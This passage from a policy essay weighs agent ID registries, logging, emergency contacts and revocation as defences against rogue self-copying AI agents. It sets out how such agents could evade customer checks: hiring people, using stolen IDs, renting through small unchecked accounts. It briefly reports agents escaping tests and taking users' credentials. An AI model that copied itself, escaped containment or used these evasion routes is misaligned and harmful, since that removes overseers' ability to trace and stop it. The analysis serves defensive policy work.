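Even so, the check makes the agent pay someone who can pass it. In the earlier example, with no earnings blocked, each copy had $36 a day left after paying for computing. Suppose a person charges $100 a day for the use of a cloud account. If the account can run only one copy, that copy can't afford the fee. If the account can run ten, each copy pays $10 and has $26 left, so growth is only a little slower. If it can run 100, each pays $1, which hardly matters. A cap on how much one verified customer can rent may therefore matter as much as the check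 itself. The cap would also force the agent to recruit more people, any of whom might become suspicious and report it.

For dangerous DNA, a hired or deceived person is a more serious problem, because the agent may need only one. An employee of a real laboratory could easily pass the customer check. The supplier would then have to recognise the dangerous sequence and ask someone at the laboratory, preferably not the person who placed the order, why the laboratory wanted it.

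### Checking everyone

Services could respond by checking every customer, whether or not they suspect the customer is an agent. A rogue agent that claimed to be human would then have to prove it.

Companies could ask customers for proof of personhood, a credential showing that someone is a real person, ideally without revealing who. If each person can get only one, it also makes it harder for one attacker to pose as thousands of customers (a Sybil attack). But a person can use the credential to open an account and then let an agent run it, so an agent could still get access by hiring someone.

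A rule that only humans may rent chips could also shut out legitimate agents, since many customers will want an agent to manage their cloud computing. Drawing on work by Adler and others, Chan and colleagues mention a better alternative, a credential that reveals only that a real person is responsible for the agent. The cloud company wouldn't have to work out whether it was dealing with a human or an agent, and customers wouldn't have to give their name to every company they dealt with.

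ID checks would mostly burden people who have nothing to do with rogue agents. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge that having to prove they aren't agents would inconvenience people, and they call wider know-your-customer rules onerous and hard to apply uniformly. Suppose a cloud company has two million customers, 200 of whom are rogue agents, and its check catches 90% of the agents but wrongly rejects 1% of people. The check would stop 180 agents and turn away about 20,000 people. Some of those people would get through on a second attempt, but others might have no suitable documents.

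The company could check only the 20,000 customers who rent the most chips, which would cut the wrongful rejections to about 200. But a copy of a rogue agent may need only a few chips, so any exemption that covers most customers may also let the copy rent enough through a small, unchecked account.

ID checks are easier to justify for money and dangerous materials than for computing power. Banks already verify every customer, so a rule against unidentified agents would add little trouble for humans. DNA suppliers have far fewer customers than cloud companies, and many are laboratories that can confirm who placed an order. Extending the checks to email, social media and ordinary shopping would affect billions of people and do much less to prevent a catastrophe.

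### Does the agent ID or the check do the work?

Most of the protection would come from suppliers checking their customers and orders, rather than from agent IDs. A cloud company could verify its customers and cap what each one rents, and a DNA supplier could refuse a dangerous order, even if agents had no IDs. But if cloud companies made no checks, a rogue agent could rent chips without an ID. Congress could require every DNA supplier to screen its orders before anyone builds a registry of agents.

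As with ordinary payments, agent IDs would mainly make strict checks less burdensome, because a bank or cloud company could relax them for identified agents. If even small renters of computing power had to show a pseudonymous ID, a registry could also add up what one principal was renting from twenty companies, none of which would see the total. That would catch an operator who used one identity for all its rentals, but not an agent that used a different stolen identity at each company.

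## Must the infrastructure exist before the first catastrophe?

A bank that refuses unidentified agents will turn away many honest customers until most of their agents have IDs. Supporters therefore want ID systems in place before a catastrophe, because nobody could build them in time afterwards. Their argument is strong for logs, emergency contacts and ways to cut an agent off, but much weaker for registering every agent.

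### Why supporters want to start now

Much of the argument comes from the infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues, although they take no position on which tools to build first. They point out that some tools work without wider adoption. A company that adds an oversight layer to its own agent benefits at once, even if nobody else has one, whereas an ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. Adoption of IDs is therefore slow at first, because few agents carry them, so websites have little reason to read them, which in turn gives operators little reason to get them.

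Nobody can create missing records after the event. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, a paper on China's national ID system for agents, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) explain that a court needs to link the harmful action to a particular agent, and that agent to a person or company. A service has to record the first link when the agent acts, and someone must already have registered the second. The Chinese system lets services that don't need a signed proof of the agent's identity accept requests without one. If an agent does harm through such a service, the first link may be missing.

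Even companies that keep good logs may be unable to combine them. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed work on this problem to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body. According to the proposal, existing logs each capture part of what happened, but companies have no common way to connect a user's request, the authority the user gave and the actions that followed. Investigators can translate log formats later, but they can match the entries only if the logs share some reference.

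Standards are also hard to replace. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol to share routes for internet traffic, but the protocol can't verify those routes. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube in Pakistan and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Chan and colleagues note that a verifiable version exists but networks have been slow to adopt it. They expect the same difficulty with agents, since a company that leaves a common protocol may lose traffic and gains little until enough others leave too. Engineers would do better to find the flaws in an ID system before banks and hospitals depend on it.

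Meanwhile, agents are improving quickly. In April 2026, *AI Identity* found that no technical standard covered the whole process of delegating authority to an agent. Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August that the standards were still at an early stage, while the speed at which agents can learn certain skills was doubling every three months. At that rate, it would increase 256-fold in two years. By comparison, signed phone calls took about eight years to reach just over half of American call traffic. The self-copying tests are more concrete evidence of rapid improvement, since two Claude models released nine months apart went from rarely succeeding to usually succeeding.

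Standards take a long time to develop, which is a reason to start early on the parts of the infrastructure that need them, but a company can improve its own logs without waiting for anyone else.

### How common must IDs be before a missing one is suspicious?

Suppose 10,000 agents use a service and one of them is a rogue agent without an ID. Let *c* be the share of the other 9,999 that carry IDs. If the service picks an unidentified agent at random, the chance that it is the rogue is

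1 / (1 + 9,999 × (1 − *c*)).

| Share of the other agents with IDs | Harmless agents without IDs | Chance that an unidentified agent is the rogue |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,999 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | About 5,000 | 1 in about 5,000 |
| 90% | About 1,000 | 1 in about 1,000 |
| 99% | About 100 | 1 in about 100 |
| 99.9% | About 10 | 1 in about 11 |

Agent IDs provide most of their benefit when coverage is nearly complete. Suppose one rogue agent without an ID is operating among 10,000 harmless agents. Raising coverage of the harmless agents from zero to 50% only doubles the chance that an unidentified agent is the rogue, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% multiplies that chance by about nine. At 50%, a service that refused every unidentified agent would turn away about 5,000 harmless agents to stop one rogue, and few businesses would do that for long. At 99.9%, it would turn away ten harmless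 agents, or its staff could check all eleven unidentified agents by hand.

This supports starting early, because a scheme that takes eight years to cover half of all agents would have done very little by then. But the required coverage rises as rogue agents become rarer. If the service had a million agents and still only one rogue, 99.9% coverage would leave about 1,000 harmless agents without IDs.

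Ordinary software makes a rogue agent even harder to pick out. If 90,000 ordinary programs also use the service and it can't tell them from agents, the rogue is one of about 90,000 unidentified visitors even when 99.9% of agents have IDs. Services could require IDs more easily if agents used the separate channels that Chan and colleagues suggest. In January 2025 they thought that encouraging agents to use these channels could be urgent. Agents then struggled with websites designed for people, so an easier channel would have attracted them, but they might soon manage without one. Many agents can now work through a customer's own browser, so easier channels probably attract them much less. Services could still draw agents to the channels by offering faster access or higher limits.

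A stolen ID defeats the inference. If the rogue has one, then at 99.9% coverage it is among nearly 10,000 agents that the service trusts, and the ten without IDs are all harmless. Higher coverage also gives a rogue more reason to steal an ID. At 50% it can go without one and look like thousands of others, but at 99.9% it stands out unless it gets one. The table is therefore useful only if the IDs are secure. A scheme that spreads fast by issuing weak credentials could reach high coverage without catching any rogues.

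The coverage that matters is the share of a single service's customers who have IDs. A cloud company could announce that everyone who rents its AI chips must have an ID by a certain date, then turn away anyone who doesn't. It could reach 99.9% coverage even if no shopping agent had ever registered. An ID system that honest customers can join easily must already exist for this to work, but not every agent on the internet has to be registered.

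### How far had the work got by December 2026?

Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged in the *International AI Safety Report* (November 2025) that it was too early to say whether ID schemes for agents would be effective or practical at scale. They listed cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering as problems real deployments would have to solve. Governments, engineers and companies have done a lot since then, but little of it tests whether IDs prevent harm, so the judgment still seems right.

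There is now broad agreement on the goal. The Singapore Consensus includes traceable identity among its principles for managing agents, although it notes that the practices behind them vary considerably in maturity. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a concept paper on agent identity, which received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). A conference programme listed NIST's next steps as a topic for 10 November.

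PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called in August for a common identity system covering agents as well as people and devices. The government had no such system across its agencies, and Cossa's office planned to start pilots in the autumn. Cossa wanted IDs mainly to control what agents can do with government data. Identifying agents on government networks should be easier than identifying strangers' agents on the open internet, because an agency can refuse to run anything without an ID on its own network.

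Much remains undecided at the IETF. Its *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* records a July session on whether to set up a working group on how agents communicate. Attendees strongly supported having a group, but they didn't support its scope as written and disagreed about what it should produce. The IETF also declined Kühlewind's request that month, though a session on the subject took place at its November meeting, IETF 127. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes a full registry for agents, but at its last update in October it was still one person's draft with no formal standing.

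A less ambitious standard is much closer to completion. It covers workload credentials, which let a running program prove its identity with a key. Notes from another IETF session in July show that the standard had reached final review and that its authors hoped to finish before the November meeting. A laboratory could use such credentials to tell its own agents apart, which OpenAI couldn't do when many of its agents shared one credential.

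Heather Flanagan, a digital identity consultant who followed several of the November sessions, reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) that engineers have often been vague about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. It is also unclear what a service needs to know about a sub-agent that another agent created. The designers of a universal registry would have to settle both questions before it issued its first ID.

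Some companies and governments are going ahead anyway. *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's networks, joined the advisory council of a project called Innovation Labs in July. The project's design, DNSid, uses cryptographic proof to tie an agent to an existing domain name, which avoids building a registry from scratch. The project has submitted the design to the IETF. Identity Digital, which owns the project, runs domain-name registries and would presumably gain customers if DNSid were adopted. A fraudster could also get a valid agent ID by registering a domain under a false identity, because the ID proves only control of the domain name.

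China may be further ahead. In July, He and colleagues wrote that the government had built its national system and would launch it to the public that quarter. Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill for a much smaller scheme.

### An early standard may fit the wrong threat

Flanagan lists several reasons to identify an agent, including settling who is liable, giving the agent better service and keeping out malicious requests. Each purpose requires different information, and some may not require the agent's identity. Most current work assumes that a person has asked an agent to do something. Kühlewind's proposal would create an audit trail from the user's intent, through a chain of delegated authority, to the agent's actions. Such a trail is well suited to resolving a disputed purchase.

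A trail from an agent to the user who authorized it is poorly suited to rogue agents, because nobody has authorized them. At Hugging Face, such a trail could have led investigators to the users whose credentials the agents had taken. Engineers worried about rogue agents might therefore rush out a standard designed for shopping agents and then be unable to replace it. The history of the Border Gateway Protocol is as much a reason to avoid haste as to start early.

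Supporters reasonably reply that waiting doesn't keep the options open, because companies are already building their own ID systems. Chan and colleagues warn that these systems may not recognise each other's IDs, and that a dominant company could prefer them to be incompatible. A restaurant can't move its Yelp reviews to Google, and an operator might also be unable to move an agent's record to a competing registry. Several incompatible private schemes could be as hard to replace as one flawed standard.

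Chan and colleagues recommend planning from the start for how to update the infrastructure. Credentials that expire within a day or so would help, because issuers could quickly change what they contain. But the services that read them would also have to update their software, which usually causes the delay. The reply is therefore more convincing for small components, which engineers can replace one at a time, than for a complete registry.

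### The registry as a target and a means of surveillance

A registry would collect information that criminals want. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs could show attackers which agents belong to rich or important users and which websites those agents visit. An attacker could then plant a prompt injection on one of those sites. They also worry that less anonymity would discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment.

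Honest companies could learn too much as well. In Flanagan's example, someone tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. That instruction reveals far more than visits to a few airline websites would. Flanagan's main concern is that identifiers could let different services link one person's activities, even if the identifiers show each service only that it is dealing with an agent.

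Hadfield and colleagues accept that centralised registries could expose sensitive information. They propose collecting little data and relying on pairwise identifiers and escrow. China's system is similar. The Ministry of Public Security knows each person's identity, and the State Information Center knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym, so neither can name an agent's owner alone. The platforms that the agent uses have neither record.

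He and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that run the system, openly admit that a government that can compel both agencies can identify anyone. Cryptography can't prevent this. They argue that the split at least makes such demands visible, because each agency would have a record of them. This should deter an official acting alone, but it offers little protection from a government that wants to watch its critics. The same weakness exists wherever one state has power over all the parties that hold the pieces. He and colleagues expect countries to choose different designs depending on the strength of their legal systems, dividing the market for agents. If services in one country won't accept another country's IDs, an agent trying to avoid being traced could choose whichever country checks least.

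A registry that can shut agents down is also dangerous if someone attacks it. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a register of the most advanced models, with penalties for commercial buyers who fail to check that a model is registered. Buyers might check every time they use a model, so suspending its registration would work as an "off-switch". An attacker who took control of the registry could switch off a model that hospitals depend on. If the attacker only knocked the registry offline, every buyer would have to choose between stopping work and using models without a check. The registry's designers should decide what buyers should do in that case, and test the plan, well before an emergency, because this is hard to do in a rush.

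### False assurance and diverted effort

A registry can work as designed and still mislead people. One example, given by He and colleagues, is a straw principal, a real person who registers an agent on behalf of somebody else. Investigators who trace the agent would get that person's name instead of the name of whoever is behind the agent. Chan and colleagues add that certificates could create a false sense of security if they promise things about an agent's behaviour that nobody knows how to guarantee.

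Regulators could make a similar mistake by treating the number of registered agents as a measure of safety. Before the July intrusion, OpenAI knew what it was running and believed its tests had no internet access. A complete register of those agents would have made the tests look even better controlled.

Supporters can fairly say that this is a problem with how people use a registry, and that drills would expose it. A government could release a harmless test agent, ask the registry to trace it and cut it off, and publish how long that took and how many services complied. If the agent was still buying things two days later, the registry's existence would not reassure people.

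The concern that work on IDs would divert effort from other safeguards is harder to dismiss. Better containment and better protection of model weights could stop an agent from escaping. Halving the chance of an escape reduces expected harm as much as halving the damage from each escape, and nobody has shown that IDs would do either. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations short of resources might concentrate on tools that work without wide adoption, such as oversight layers and rollbacks.

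Most of the work on identifying agents at the IETF and the payment networks is done by people who wouldn't otherwise be securing model weights. But legislators have limited time, and a law that requires every agent to register could easily take the place of one that requires laboratories to secure their models. Laboratories' own security teams would also have to both identify agents and secure models. It would be best for them to start with measures that serve both purposes, such as separate credentials for each running agent, which help staff trace an agent and also limit what it can access.

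### What has to come early, and what can wait

Logs have to come first, because they can't be recreated after a catastrophe. AI companies can keep them without a registry or a law, although a law may be necessary for companies that don't want to keep evidence against themselves. Companies need to agree on a shared reference for matching log entries, which makes Kühlewind's proposal more urgent than most of the others. They could also agree in advance to stop deleting records as soon as one of them reports a serious incident.

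Emergency contacts are even easier to set up. A few dozen AI companies, cloud companies and banks could each name a team that answers at any hour and agree on what evidence a victim should send. This needs no new standard, but it has to be done before an attack, because a victim in the middle of one can't negotiate over confidentiality with a company that may turn out to be responsible.

Revocation takes more preparation, because it works only if services' software keeps checking whether an ID is still valid, and services can't add these checks in the middle of an emergency. In the system that He and colleagues describe, services that require accountability check at every request, so a revoked agent's next request fails. If a service instead checked only at the start of an eight-hour session, an agent making ten requests a second could make up to 288,000 more after its ID was revoked.

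There is also a good case for registering the most advanced models early, as Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large each model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. They would have to register any model larger than those the government already understands, even if nobody yet knows whether models of that size are dangerous. Hadfield argues that officials can't write sensible rules for systems they know nothing about. This is persuasive for models, because only a few companies build the most advanced ones, but less so for agents, because officials could never read the records of billions of them.

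Universal registration can wait because it would achieve little until it was almost complete, would do the most damage to privacy, and would commit everyone to a design while engineers still disagree about what an ID should identify. Governments could begin with agents that companies run and with the few services where a rogue agent could do the most harm. They could register people's personal AI assistants later, if at all.

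Waiting is risky because if a government suddenly required every agent to register, registries would have to accept millions of applications within days. They couldn't check each one properly, so a rogue agent could register along with everyone else. Governments should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify a wider scheme, and it should be evidence that is likely to appear before a catastrophe. One example might be a confirmed case of an agent with no owner renting its own servers. Even that could come too late if the agent spread within days, because no country could register its agents that fast.
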